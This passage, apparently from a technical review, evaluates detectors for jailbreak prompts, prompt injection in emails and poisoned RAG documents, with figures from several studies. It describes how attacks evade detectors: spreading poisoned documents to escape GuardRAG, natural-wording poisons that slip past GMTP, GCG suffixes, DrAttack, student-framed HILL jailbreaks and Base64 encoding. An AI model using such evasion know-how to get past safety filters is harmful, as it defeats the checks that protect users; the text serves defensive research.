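The procedure becomes stricter when attacks are rare. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs, raising 100 alarms with a target of 10% requires p-values of 0.0001 or less. The lowest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so the developer needs at least 9,999 calibration prompts before the procedure can raise those alarms. The forest must also rank nearly all the attacks above 99.99% of benign prompts. Calibration cannot improve the ranking, so if the forest ranks attacks poorly, the procedure meets its target by flagging very few inputs.

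### Isolation forests on malicious prompts

Splitting the benign prompts wastes data and makes the result depend on a random split. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) avoids the split. In its basic form, the method trains the forest on the benign reference prompts and the new prompts together, without labels to tell them apart. The forest treats a new benign prompt the same way as the reference prompts, so comparing their scores is still fair.

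They replace p-values with e-values. An e-value is a number, never negative, that averages at most 1 for a benign prompt, so a high value is evidence that the prompt is not benign. For a score threshold $T$, a new prompt that scores below $T$ gets an e-value of 0, and one that scores $T$ or more gets

$$e = \frac{n+1}{1 + \text{number of reference prompts that score at least } T}.$$

The program picks the lowest $T$ that keeps the estimated share of false alarms within the target. It then flags $k$ prompts if each has an e-value of at least $m/(\alpha k)$.

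Suppose 19 of 2,000 reference prompts and 10 of 100 new prompts reach the threshold. Each of the 10 gets an e-value of 2,001/20, or just over 100. With a target of 10%, flagging 10 prompts requires e-values of at least $100/(0.1 \times 10) = 100$, so the program flags all 10. About one in 100 reference prompts reached the threshold, so about one of the 10 flagged new prompts is likely to be a false alarm.

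With a single forest for all the prompts, e-values and p-values lead to the same alarms. When each new prompt has its own forest or its own choice of embedding, the p-values can depend on one another in ways that break the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee, and the paper includes an example where this happens. E-values keep the guarantee under any dependence.

Lee and colleagues tested this version on labelled prompts that Ayub and Majumdar published in 2024. Each trial used 2,000 benign reference prompts and 100 new ones, of which 20 were malicious. The 12 candidate detectors each paired one of three embeddings (from OpenAI, OctoAI and the small model MiniLM) with a forest of 50, 100, 200 or 400 trees. For each new prompt, the program estimated how many alarms each candidate would raise and combined the scores of the top three. The group ran 1,000 trials at each of four target rates, from 10%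 to 40%.

Lee and colleagues chart the detection rates (power) in the main text but do not state the figures there. The combined detector came close to the best of the 12 candidates, chosen with hindsight, and generally beat both the worst candidate and the best version that split the data. This is useful to a developer who doesn't know which embedding to choose. However, all the comparisons are between isolation forests, so they do not establish that any of the 12 candidates is good.

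The test was also easier than live traffic in one respect, because a fifth of the new prompts were malicious. That is 200 times the share in the example with 100,000 inputs, so the procedure could use a much looser threshold.

The guarantee holds whatever malicious prompts look like, so an attacker who rewrites a prompt can escape detection but cannot push the false discovery rate above its target. The guarantee may fail, however, if new benign prompts don't follow the reference distribution, either because the reference prompts came from a few selected users or because people have started asking about a new subject. Lee and colleagues have a weighted version for this problem, but it requires the developer to know how the distribution has changed.

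### Poisoned documents are close to one another

A retrieval-augmented generation system retrieves several documents for each question, so a detector can compare them. Attackers often plant several documents that support the same false answer. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the distances between the embeddings of such documents. They used three attacks on 100 questions from each of three collections, for 900 cases in total.

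In 896 of the 900 cases, the poisoned documents were on average closer to one another than to the benign documents retrieved for the same question. In 862 cases, a clustering program put all the poisoned documents in one group. For one attack on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the average distance was 0.38 between two poisoned documents, 0.68 between two benign ones, and 0.72 between a poisoned document and a benign one.

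Isolation forests rely on anomalies being "few and different", but the poisoned documents may make up half of what the system retrieves, and they form the densest part of it. In one of Jiao and colleagues' examples, the question is what title a football statistics body gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. The correct answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", but five of the ten retrieved documents are poisoned and name him the best defender. Each poisoned document is between 0.32 and 0.36 from its nearest neighbour, while the other five are between 0.61 and 0.95 from theirs.

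A detector that scored these ten documents by distance to the nearest neighbour would rate every poisoned one as more normal than every legitimate one, so its AUROC would be 0. A forest fitted to the same ten would probably make a similar mistake, since random cuts are more likely to fall in the wide gaps around the legitimate documents.

The outcome could change if the forest learned from the whole knowledge base. The Natural Questions knowledge base has about 2.7 million documents, so five planted ones would be few, and a random subsample of 256 would almost never include any. Detection would then depend entirely on the poisoned documents being different from the rest.

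### Poisoned documents are also close to the question

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, plotted the embeddings of 100 questions along with the most relevant clean and poisoned documents. The poisoned documents lay close to the questions because the attacker had designed them to be retrieved. Relevant legitimate documents are also close to the question, so Kim and colleagues warn that a detector using only the embeddings risks confusing poisoned documents with legitimate ones.

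This also helps explain the clustering. If two documents are each within distance $r$ of the same question, they are at most $2r$ apart. An attacker who pulls several documents towards one question therefore pulls them towards each other.

Kim and colleagues also tested a simple outlier score, the length of the embedding vector. It filtered out at most 2% of the poisoned documents from PoisonedRAG, an attack that tailors documents to specific questions. Vector length is only one score, and they did not test an isolation forest, but the result shows that an attack can succeed without producing a vector of unusual length.

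Their own detector, GMTP, examines the words instead. It uses gradients to find up to ten tokens that contribute most to the similarity between document and question, then masks them one at a time and uses a BERT model to predict each one. The score is the average probability that BERT assigns to the five least predictable tokens. GMTP removes a document if its score is less than a tenth of the average for relevant documents.

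With one common retrieval model, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of poisoned documents from all three attacks. A filter that measures how predictable the whole text is did equally well on two of them, but caught only 21% to 62% of documents from the third, which uses more natural wording. All three attacks add tokens to raise the similarity, but the poisoned documents in the Schmeichel example are ordinary English sentences, so GMTP might not flag them.

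### Flagging the cluster instead of the outlier

GuardRAG reverses the usual logic by treating a tight group of documents as suspicious:

1. Retrieve ten documents instead of the usual five, and drop near-duplicates.
2. Find each document's distance to its nearest neighbour, sort these distances, and locate the largest gap between consecutive values. The midpoint of the gap becomes the clustering threshold. In the Schmeichel example, the gap runs from 0.36 to 0.61, so the threshold is 0.49. If the midpoint exceeds a cap based on typical benign documents, the program forms no clusters.
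3. Group documents that are closer than the threshold, using the average distance between groups.
4. Score every cluster $C$ with at least three documents, and remove the one with the highest score.

The score is approximately

$$S(C) = \cos(q, \mu_C)\cdot \ln(|C|+1)\cdot \frac{1}{\sigma_C},$$

where $q$ is the question's embedding, $\mu_C$ is the centre of the cluster and $\sigma_C$ is the average distance of its documents from that centre. A cluster scores high if it is relevant to the question, large and compact.

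Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG with Llama-2-13B as the chatbot and five poisoned documents per question. Without a defence, between 77% and 87% of the answers contained the attacker's false claim, depending on the collection. GuardRAG reduced this to between 2% and 8%. It also removed 3% to 10% of the benign documents.

An informed attacker can spread the documents out. When Jiao and colleagues divided the five documents into two groups with different content, the attack still succeeded only 6% of the time. A stronger attacker wrote 15 candidates for each question and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose five that were less concentrated but still likely to be retrieved. This attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without a defence. Spreading documents out makes each one more isolated, so an outlier detector might catch some that GuardRAG misses, but Jiao and colleagues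 did not test the two together.

Benign documents can also form a tight cluster, since several reliable sources often report the same fact in similar words. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to unpoisoned results, GuardRAG removed 36% of the benign documents, and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%. In another case, it grouped five poisoned and four correct documents about a town in Pennsylvania into one cluster and removed all nine, leaving only a page of apartment listings.

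Kim and colleagues saw an even larger drop in accuracy with TrustRAG, another defence that removes dense clusters. On unpoisoned questions from Natural Questions, the share of correct answers fell from 59.5% to 36%. TrustRAG also has the chatbot compare the documents with its own knowledge, so the clustering step may have caused only part of the drop.

GuardRAG removes documents only when it finds at least three similar ones. The attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe uses a single poisoned document, so there would be no cluster for GuardRAG to detect.

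## Do harmful prompts lie outside the distribution of ordinary prompts?

Some harmful prompts do, but plainly worded ones often lie among ordinary prompts, and several standard detectors rate them as more typical than safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues tested this most directly with T3 ("Trust The Typical"), a detector trained only on safe prompts. T3 usually outperforms the standard detectors, but its best results come from tests in which the harmful texts differ from the safe ones in form as well as content.

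### Harmful prompts that look too typical

Ganguly and colleagues adapted nine out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors from image research and fitted them to the embeddings of safe prompts, mostly questions and instructions for chatbots. They tested the detectors on six collections of harmful prompts. Of the 54 AUROCs, 41 were below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

ViM, one of the nine, measures how much of an embedding lies outside the directions in which normal embeddings mainly vary. Its AUROC on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful instructions, was 0.14, which means it scored a random safe prompt as more unusual than a random harmful one 86% of the time.

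The methods may have failed partly because they had to be adapted to text. Several of the nine need a classifier's outputs, which an embedding model doesn't provide, so the group trained a substitute to distinguish safe texts from synthetic background data. But simpler methods that work directly on embeddings also failed. Across the six collections, AUROCs ranged from 0.22 to 0.54 for the Mahalanobis distance and from 0.22 to 0.67 for the distance to the nearest neighbours.

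A likely reason is that many of these harmful prompts are short, clear requests, such as one in the AdvBench collection for ways to obtain and use firearms illegally. Safe prompts can be long, obscure or full of pasted text, which may put them further from the average.

The geometry of embeddings may add to the problem. In the previous section's idealised embedding with 1,024 independent coordinates, all vectors have nearly the same length, so they form a thin shell with almost nothing inside it. Ganguly and colleagues measured 10,000 safe embeddings and found that their distances from the mean closely followed this pattern. A prompt much closer to the mean than the shell is therefore unusual, but a detector that flags only large distances will rate it as extremely normal.

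Reversing the scores would not solve the problem. A reversed ViM would have an AUROC of 0.86 on MaliciousInstruct but only 0.21 on harmful prompts about computer code, where the original ViM reached 0.79. Another of the nine, fDBD, beat chance on all six collections but had an AUROC of only 0.29 on the code prompts. A developer would need labelled attacks to decide whether to reverse each score, and that choice could still be wrong for a new attack.

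### How T3 measures typicality

T3 describes where a prompt lies relative to its neighbours, then learns which descriptions are normal for safe prompts. It first embeds each prompt with three different models and scales each embedding to length 1. In each embedding space, it compares the new prompt $y$ with $m$ safe reference prompts $x_1, \dots, x_m$.

Around each reference prompt, T3 draws a ball $B(x_i)$ that reaches the $k$-th nearest of the other reference prompts. It also draws a ball $B(y)$ around the new prompt, but this one reaches the $k$-th nearest of the other new prompts being scored at the same time. The two sets of balls give four measures:

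- Precision is 1 if $y$ falls inside at least one $B(x_i)$, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of balls $B(x_i)$ that contain $y$, divided by $km$.
- Recall is the share of the reference prompts that fall inside $B(y)$.
- Coverage is 1 if at least one reference prompt falls inside $B(y)$, and 0 otherwise.

A new prompt from the same distribution as the reference prompts falls inside $k$ of their balls on average. A prompt far from every reference prompt falls inside none, so its precision and density are 0.

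T3 computes four measures in each of three embeddings, which gives 12 numbers per prompt. It fits one of two models to the numbers from safe prompts. A Gaussian mixture describes them as a combination of bell-shaped distributions, while a one-class SVM draws a boundary around them. Either model can flag a prompt that lies inside unusually many balls as well as one that lies inside too few, which may help detect harmful prompts that look too typical.

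Ganguly and colleagues trained the main version of T3 on about 40,000 prompts but found that a few hundred were often enough. They describe the data as free of harmful examples, but their appendix lists Anthropic's hh-rlhf collection among the sources, and they say elsewhere that even the preferred answers in that collection contain a lot of toxic text. If such text entered the reference set, T3 learned to treat some of it as normal.

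### What T3 catches and misses

The FPR@95 figures that Ganguly and colleagues publish for T3 fit the image papers' convention rather than the definition in their own paper. The figures appear to give the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it flags 5% of safe ones. In one test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, they report an FPR@95 of 4.35%, which equals 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. Likewise, the AdvBench figure of 17.31% equals 90 of its 520 harmful prompts.

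The table uses this reading for T3 with the one-class SVM. DuoGuard is a small safety classifier trained on labelled examples of harmful text.

| Harmful prompts | ViM, AUROC | DuoGuard, AUROC | T3, AUROC | T3, published FPR@95 (share missed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 17% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 45% |
| HarmBench | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 59% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 68% |
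| BeaverTails | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 88% |
| XSTest | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 88% |

T3 caught most harmful prompts from AdvBench but only about one in eight from BeaverTails and XSTest. DuoGuard had a higher average AUROC (0.80, compared with 0.76 for T3), but at the strict threshold it missed an average of 91% of harmful prompts, while T3 missed 61%. T3 is therefore the better filter when a service can tolerate few false alarms. However, a 5% false positive rate is still far too high when attacks are as rare as in the earlier example, with 100 among 100,000 inputs.

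The Gaussian mixture did better than the one-class SVM on four of the six collections and worse on the other two. Its AUROC was higher on XSTest, at 0.68, and lower on JailbreakBench, at 0.76. Choosing between the two models would again require labelled attacks.

T3 did much better on hate speech and toxic comments. Its AUROC was at least 0.96 on all six such collections, and it missed only 2% of offensive social-media posts in OffensEval. For prompts that broke rules on computer code or human resources, it missed less than 1%.

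The embedding model affects these results considerably. When the group switched to embedding models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the share of OffensEval posts that T3 missed rose from 2% to about 40%. Larger embedding models are usually better at representing meaning, so this increase suggests that T3 does not depend on meaning alone.

### The other prompts in the batch

Two of the four measures, recall and coverage, depend on which other new prompts T3 scores at the same time. A benchmark's test set includes hundreds or thousands of similar harmful prompts. Their nearest neighbours among the new prompts are one another, so the ball around each is small and contains few safe reference prompts.

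Suppose T3 has 20,000 reference prompts, scores 10,000 new prompts at once, and uses $k = 5$. If the new prompts are safe, each ball contains about 10 reference prompts on average. If the new prompts are all harmful, and safe prompts are 1% as common as harmful ones around a given point, the ball there contains 0.1 reference prompts on average. Coverage is then 1 about 10% of the time, whereas for safe prompts it is almost always 1.

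When there is only one harmful prompt among 31 ordinary ones, recall and coverage carry no information about it, so T3 has to rely on precision and density. Any one reference prompt and the 31 ordinary prompts come from the same distribution, so when we rank these 32 by distance from the harmful prompt, the reference prompt is equally likely to take any place. Its chance of being among the closest five is 5/32, however far away the harmful prompt lies. The chance would be the same if a safe prompt replaced the harmful one.

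Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 without its two batch measures on four collections of harmful text. With only precision and density, it missed between 21% and 35% of the texts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with between 0.1% and 1.6% with all four measures. The higher miss rates are probably the better guide to how T3 would handle a single harmful prompt in live traffic. The team did not repeat this comparison on jailbreak collections, but plain nearest-neighbour distance, which resembles density, had an AUROC of only 0.42 on AdvBench, where T3 reached 0.96.

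For live use, T3 scores requests in batches of 32, with smaller batches as a fallback, but the paper gives no rule for a request that arrives alone. The live tests measured speed, not detection, and T3 added between 1.5% and 6% to the running time.

A fixed set of comparison prompts would make the scores repeatable, but if those prompts were all ordinary, the 5/32 argument would still apply. The set would have to include attacks to be useful, and T3 would then no longer use only safe prompts.

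Batch scoring helps against an attacker who sends many similar prompts at once, the case an isolation forest handles badly. But it could also flag a burst of harmless prompts, such as those from a class of students asking about the same exercise.

### Harm or source?

In most of these experiments, the safe test prompts came from the same collections as the safe training prompts, while the harmful texts came from elsewhere. T3 could therefore do well by recognising the source of a text without detecting harm. For example, OffensEval consists of social-media posts, so a detector that could only tell such posts from chatbot instructions would score well. Testing T3 on harmless posts from the same sites would show whether it does more than recognise the source.

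WildGuardMix labels prompts as harmful or harmless, so Ganguly and colleagues could have used it to run such a control. However, they took only its harmful and adversarial prompts and drew the safe ones from their usual collections. T3's AUROC on the human-labelled part of WildGuardMix was 0.89.

The same problem affects the 46-prompt test. Its harmful prompts came from HILL, a jailbreak method that turns a forbidden request into a student's question, such as one about a chemical reaction. T3 missed two of them and had an AUROC of 0.98. The group takes this as evidence that harmful intent leaves unusual patterns even in innocent-looking questions. But the safe prompts came from Dolly, a general collection of instructions, so T3 may have reacted to the student framing rather than harmful intent. Testing T3 on harmless questions with the same framing could distinguish the two explanations.

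In one test, the harmless and harmful prompts did come from the same source, OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts are ones that chatbots tend to refuse by mistake. After learning from 3,500 of the harmless prompts, T3 separated the rest from the harmful ones with an AUROC of 0.93 and missed 25% of the harmful prompts at a 5% false positive rate. This is the best evidence that T3 can detect something besides the source, although the 600 harmful prompts were again in the test set together.

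In hh-rlhf, people compared two answers to the same conversation and chose the better one. When the group treated the chosen answers as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, every method scored close to 0.5. The two answers may differ by a single word, and their embeddings typically had a cosine similarity above 0.95. By contrast, nearly every method could separate mathematics problems from questions about cooking or philosophy.

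### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much training on other examples from the same source improves a detector of malicious prompts. The study combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Its detectors were linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in a language model's hidden layer and turn it into a probability. Unlike T3, they were trained on labelled attacks and did not use semantic embeddings.

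Standard tests split every dataset between training and testing, and a probe on Llama-3.1-8B tested this way had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then left out each dataset in turn, training the probe on the others and testing it on the one left out. The AUROC over all these predictions was 0.912. Across four language models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The table compares the probe's accuracy on six datasets in the two settings. The test prompts differ somewhat between the columns.

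| Dataset | Other examples in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

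When the probe was trained without Enron emails, it classified 17% of them as malicious, compared with less than 1% of the held-out Dolly prompts. An unfamiliar source of harmless text can therefore cause many false alarms. T3 might have the same problem, because it is designed to flag text unlike its reference prompts.

Prompts carry clear traces of the dataset they come from. A classifier using the model's internal features identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for random guessing. Semantic embeddings show a weaker effect, with an average similarity of 0.635 within a dataset and 0.545 between datasets. Since 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, a classifier could label every prompt in one of them correctly just by recognising the dataset.

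Fomin tried to remove the traces by deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Detection of emails with injected instructions rose by 21 points, but detection of instructions planted in the outputs of software tools fell by 34. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The signals of source and harm therefore appear to overlap enough that removing one damages the other. Six other standard remedies, including domain-adversarial training and several ways of reweighting the examples, also failed to close the gap.

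Fomin also tested the Mahalanobis distance, measured from each prompt to the average malicious prompt and the average harmless one. Its accuracy on held-out datasets was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for the probe. It flagged only 7% of the Enron emails but did much worse than the probe on malicious instructions hidden in documents and emails. In one collection of injected emails, it caught 34%, while the probe caught 71%. A malicious sentence inside a long, ordinary email may move the email's vector only slightly.

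### Thresholds differ between datasets

Even when a detector ranks the prompts in a new dataset well, its default threshold may be wrong for them. In Fomin's experiments, the best threshold on the probe's probability ranged from 0.01 for two datasets to 0.73 for another. For all the datasets combined, it was 0.01, compared with the default of 0.5. On BIPIA, a set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, the F1 score was 17 points lower with the default threshold than with the best one.

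Reflex-Guard (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026), a classifier that runs on compact semantic embeddings, has a similar problem. Its default threshold of 0.25 caught every attack that added a GCG suffix, the gradient-built string described earlier. Catching prompts from DrAttack, which splits a forbidden request into pieces and hides them in a harmless template, required a threshold of 0.03.

A developer could use the lower threshold for all prompts, but Reflex-Guard would then block any prompt with at least a 3% estimated chance of being harmful. Choosing a threshold for each kind of attack requires knowing in advance which kind will be used.

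Conformal calibration, which some isolation forests use, would not solve this problem, because its guarantee can fail when harmless prompts come from a new source.

### Comparing a prompt with a clean version of itself

Differences of topic matter less if a detector compares each prompt with a harmless version of itself. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to find instructions injected into emails. Its method, ZEDD, embeds a text and its clean counterpart and measures the drift, which is the cosine distance between the two vectors. GPS uses the same distance when it masks a word. If the clean version keeps everything but the attack, a large drift suggests that the original contained one. ZEDD resembles feature squeezing, with a rewriter as the squeezer, but it compares embeddings instead of a model's answers.

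The group used LLMail-Inject, a collection of emails that people wrote to hijack an email assistant. GPT-3.5 rewrote each email to remove the malicious instructions and keep the rest. For comparison, the group also generated pairs in which both texts were clean. The group tested ZEDD on 51,603 pairs, half of which included an injected email.

With an embedding model based on Mistral, ZEDD caught 94% of the injected emails and classified 95.6% of all pairs correctly. The reported false positive rate was 2.3%, although the published precision and recall imply about 3.3%. With Sentence-BERT, a smaller model, ZEDD caught 82% of the injected emails.

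"Zero-shot" describes how ZEDD runs after training. Sekar and colleagues first fine-tuned each embedding model on labelled pairs from the same email collection. Each model learned to give clean pairs similar vectors and to move the vectors of injected emails away from those of their clean versions. It may also have learned to tell human-written attacks from machine-written text, in which case ZEDD would have the source problem too.

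ZEDD's threshold also depends on how common attacks are in the test. The method fits two bell curves to the drift scores, one for clean pairs and one for injected pairs, and locates the point where they cross. The threshold is also meant to flag about half of all pairs, which matches the share of attacks in the test. If only one email in a thousand were an attack, the second curve would have almost no data to fit.

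Obtaining the clean version is the harder problem in practice. In the experiment, GPT-3.5 was told to remove the malicious parts from emails already known to contain attacks. A live system would have to send every incoming email to such a rewriter. A rewriter that can reliably find and remove the attack already does most of the detection, and the attacker can try to mislead it too.

### When disguise moves the embedding

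Disguising a prompt can make it easier or harder to detect as an outlier. *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks* (Mashaido and Das, 2026) studies prompts disguised with lookalike letters from other alphabets, invisible characters, emoji and fragments of instructions. Mashaido and Das generated 10,000 clean prompts and 10,000 disguised ones from templates, plus 10,000 with an instruction added at the start and 10,000 with one added at the end.

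They then trained three versions of BERT to tell the four groups apart, and each was right more than 99% of the time. In the last layer of one of them, DistilBERT, two clean prompts were 1.7 units apart on average, while a clean prompt and a disguised one were 24.3 units apart. Most disguised prompts would therefore be easy to detect as outliers in this space.

A few disguised prompts lay close to clean ones. The closest was 1.02 units from a clean prompt, less than the typical distance between two clean prompts. Mashaido and Das call this "latent embedding collapse" and argue that high accuracy hides a weakness in how the model represents attacks.

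The published averages and spreads suggest that the overlap is small. They are consistent with about 3% of disguised prompts lying among the clean ones and the rest lying about 25 units away. Since disguised prompts make up a quarter of the data, that 3% is about 0.8% of all prompts, close to DistilBERT's overall error rate of 0.7%. The prompts that "collapsed" may therefore be mostly the ones DistilBERT misclassified, although Mashaido and Das describe them as correctly classified. The program also applied its disguises at random, so some of these prompts may have changed very little.

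Models trained to recognise these four groups will separate them, so the distances between the groups are little evidence of how general-purpose embeddings would place them. Ahmed and colleagues found that prompts encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, had similar embeddings to harmless prompts in the model they used. Reflex-Guard therefore decodes such strings before embedding the prompt, and with this step it caught all the Base64 attacks in its test. Decoding works only for encodings the developer has anticipated.

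### Learning from known attacks

Many detectors train a classifier on the embeddings of labelled attacks instead of looking for outliers. An early example, *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025), came from NVIDIA researchers in December 2024. It compared several methods and found that random forests usually worked best. Unlike an isolation forest, a random forest chooses its cuts to separate labelled classes.

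The training set contained about 17,000 prompts, fewer than a tenth of them jailbreaks. The best detector's results depended heavily on where the test prompts came from.

| Test set | F1 score | Jailbreaks missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the training collections | 0.83 | 22% | 0.9% |
| ToxicChat | 0.28 | 81% | 0.2% |
| JailbreakHub | 0.96 | 4% | 0.4% |

JailbreakHub, which Galinkin and Sablotny call the most realistic test set, comes from the same research project as most of the training data. Many of the prompts therefore probably share a source, which makes the detector's good result on JailbreakHub weaker evidence that it generalises. ToxicChat is a more independent test, though its labels are imperfect, and the detector missed four out of five jailbreaks in it.

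The best detector, which used an embedding model from the company Snowflake, missed 81% of the ToxicChat jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakHub. With one of NVIDIA's own embedding models, the forest missed fewer of the jailbreaks (30%) but wrongly flagged more of the harmless prompts (14%).

Reflex-Guard shows why such classifiers remain attractive. Ahmed and colleagues report that it caught 95.9% of harmful prompts. It took 38 milliseconds per prompt in their report, compared with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to judge safety. It also runs locally, so a hospital or law firm would not have to send prompts to an outside service.

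Fomin's results suggest how much worse such a classifier may perform on new attacks. The probe recognised 71% of plainly harmful requests on average when the dataset containing them was held out of training, and 45% when every such dataset was held out. This supports the complaint by Ganguly and colleagues that defences trained on known attacks miss new kinds, though T3 has not solved that problem either.

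Stricter thresholds make the losses larger. At a false positive rate of 3.0%, the probe caught 64% of harmful requests and 56% of jailbreaks from datasets it was not trained on. At 0.4%, it caught 46% of the harmful requests and 20% of the jailbreaks. None of these attackers had tried to evade the probe.

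## Does it help to examine the model's answers as well as the prompt?

Examining the answers probably helps, because they show whether an attack worked, which a prompt can't. But most of the evidence comes from small tests, and a detector that uses answers can't work until the model has started to produce one.

### The same request, different outcomes

A prompt has the same semantic embedding whichever chatbot receives it, but chatbots respond to it differently. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models and had another language model classify the answers. Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 78.5%. Larsen ran each prompt 20 times per model with different random seeds and levels of randomness. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the answers were a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full compliance.

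Small changes of wording can matter even more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. Because such answers can be extremely rare, they sampled from a deliberately less safe version of the model and corrected for the difference in probabilities. For a prompt asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million for Phi-4 and one in 5,000 for Qwen2.5-7B. The worst of 25 rewordings, which asked how to spread such beliefs "most potently", raised the chances to 19% and 45%.

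A good embedding should place the two wordings close together, so a prompt detector would give them similar scores. That is fine for finding harmful requests, since both wordings ask for the same thing, but it is a problem for finding attacks that succeed.

### Why a refusal is hard to measure

The simplest way to check an answer is to look for stock phrases such as "I cannot", but models refuse in many different ways. *NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the meaning of an answer with that of known refusals. Ordinary embeddings work poorly for this because they give "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" similar vectors.

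In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) found that negating a sentence lowered its similarity score from a standard embedding model by only 0.14, while substituting an unrelated sentence lowered it by 0.98. They then retrained BLEURT, a model that scores how well one sentence matches another, using negation data in which half the sentence pairs were negated, labelled 0, and half were paraphrases, labelled 1. With the resulting model, NegBLEURT, negation lowered the score by 0.93.

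Sleem and colleagues first used NegBLEURT in a test that resembles feature squeezing. They took 161 harmful prompts, randomly altered between 1% and 25% of each, and sampled ten answers $R_1, \dots, R_{10}$. Their measure of consistency was the average similarity $S$ of the most typical answer to the other nine:

$$\mu = \max_i \frac{1}{9}\sum_{j \neq i} S(R_i, R_j).$$

The researchers expected answers to vary more when an attack succeeded. Cosine similarity scores for successful and failed attacks overlapped heavily. NegBLEURT scores separated the two better but still overlapped when the prompts had changed a lot, so the researchers added a fixed set of refusals for comparison.

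### An isolation forest built around refusals

The finished detector examines one answer at a time:

1. Split the answer into sentences and use a ready-made classifier to label each one as refusal, apology or information. Keep the sentence that scores highest as a refusal or apology, or the first sentence if there is none. Trim it to 15–20 words if necessary.
2. Compute the sentence's embedding, which has 768 numbers.
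3. Compute its NegBLEURT score against each of about 50 typical refusals, and its cosine similarity to the centre of their embeddings.
4. Copy the NegBLEURT scores until they fill 768 places, and do the same with the cosine similarity. Together with the embedding, this gives 2,304 numbers.
5. Use an isolation forest to check whether the answer is an outlier among the refusals.

The copying gives each of the three parts about a third of the forest's random cuts. Without it, the cosine similarity would be one number among about 800, and few cuts would use it. The method therefore falls between AEAE, whose forest receives two chosen numbers per image, and a forest that receives only a raw embedding.

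Sleem and colleagues say the method has no preset thresholds, but they set the forest to expect exactly one outlier. Given 50 reference refusals and one answer, the forest flags the answer only if it is the easiest of the 51 to isolate. An answer that closely resembles the refusals would be flagged by chance about 2% of the time.

They tested the detector on answers from Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether an attack had succeeded. "Altered" is the average for three versions of the prompts with 25% of the text changed. JailGuard varies the prompt and measures how much the answers diverge, so it closely resembles feature squeezing.

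| Method | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, altered | Gemma 2, original | Gemma 2, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegBLEURT Forest | 89.4% | 88.4% | 90.1% | 86.8% |
| Refusal phrases | 43.5% | 87.8% | 85.1% | 77.2% |
| Predictability of the text | 60.9% | 82.0% | 72.1% | 65.6% |
| JailGuard | 55.9% | 85.7% | 75.2% | 68.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 57.8% | 85.9% | 98.8% | 76.8% |

On the original prompts, NegBLEURT Forest caught every successful attack. The published rates imply that it also flagged 17 of 85 failed attacks on Llama 2 (20%) and 16 of 96 on Gemma 2 (17%). These false positive rates are far above 2%, so real refusals probably differ from the reference set.

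The results for altered prompts are harder to compare. For Gemma 2 prompts with reordered words, the rates imply 36 successful attacks in the rivals' test but 84 in NegBLEURT Forest's, so the answers or their labels must have differed. On the altered Llama 2 prompts, few attacks succeeded in the rivals' tests, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been right 88.6% of the time.

A more serious limitation is that all 161 prompts were harmful. The detector measures whether an answer differs from a refusal, so it would probably flag the answers to most harmless questions, such as a request for a soup recipe. A live service would therefore need another way to select suspicious prompts first.

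An answer to a harmful prompt may be harmless even if it isn't a refusal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate requests into less common languages. The success rate was 96% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model also considered how specific and convincing the answers were. In a sample of 50 answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

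Sleem and colleagues also tested their detector with parts removed. Without the NegBLEURT scores, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.76 on Llama 2 and to 0.77 on Gemma 2. Removing the raw embedding lowered F1 to 0.83 on Llama 2 but raised it to 0.90 on Gemma 2. The chosen measurements therefore contributed more than the raw embedding, which fits the poor record of isolation forests on raw embeddings.

### How many answers are enough?

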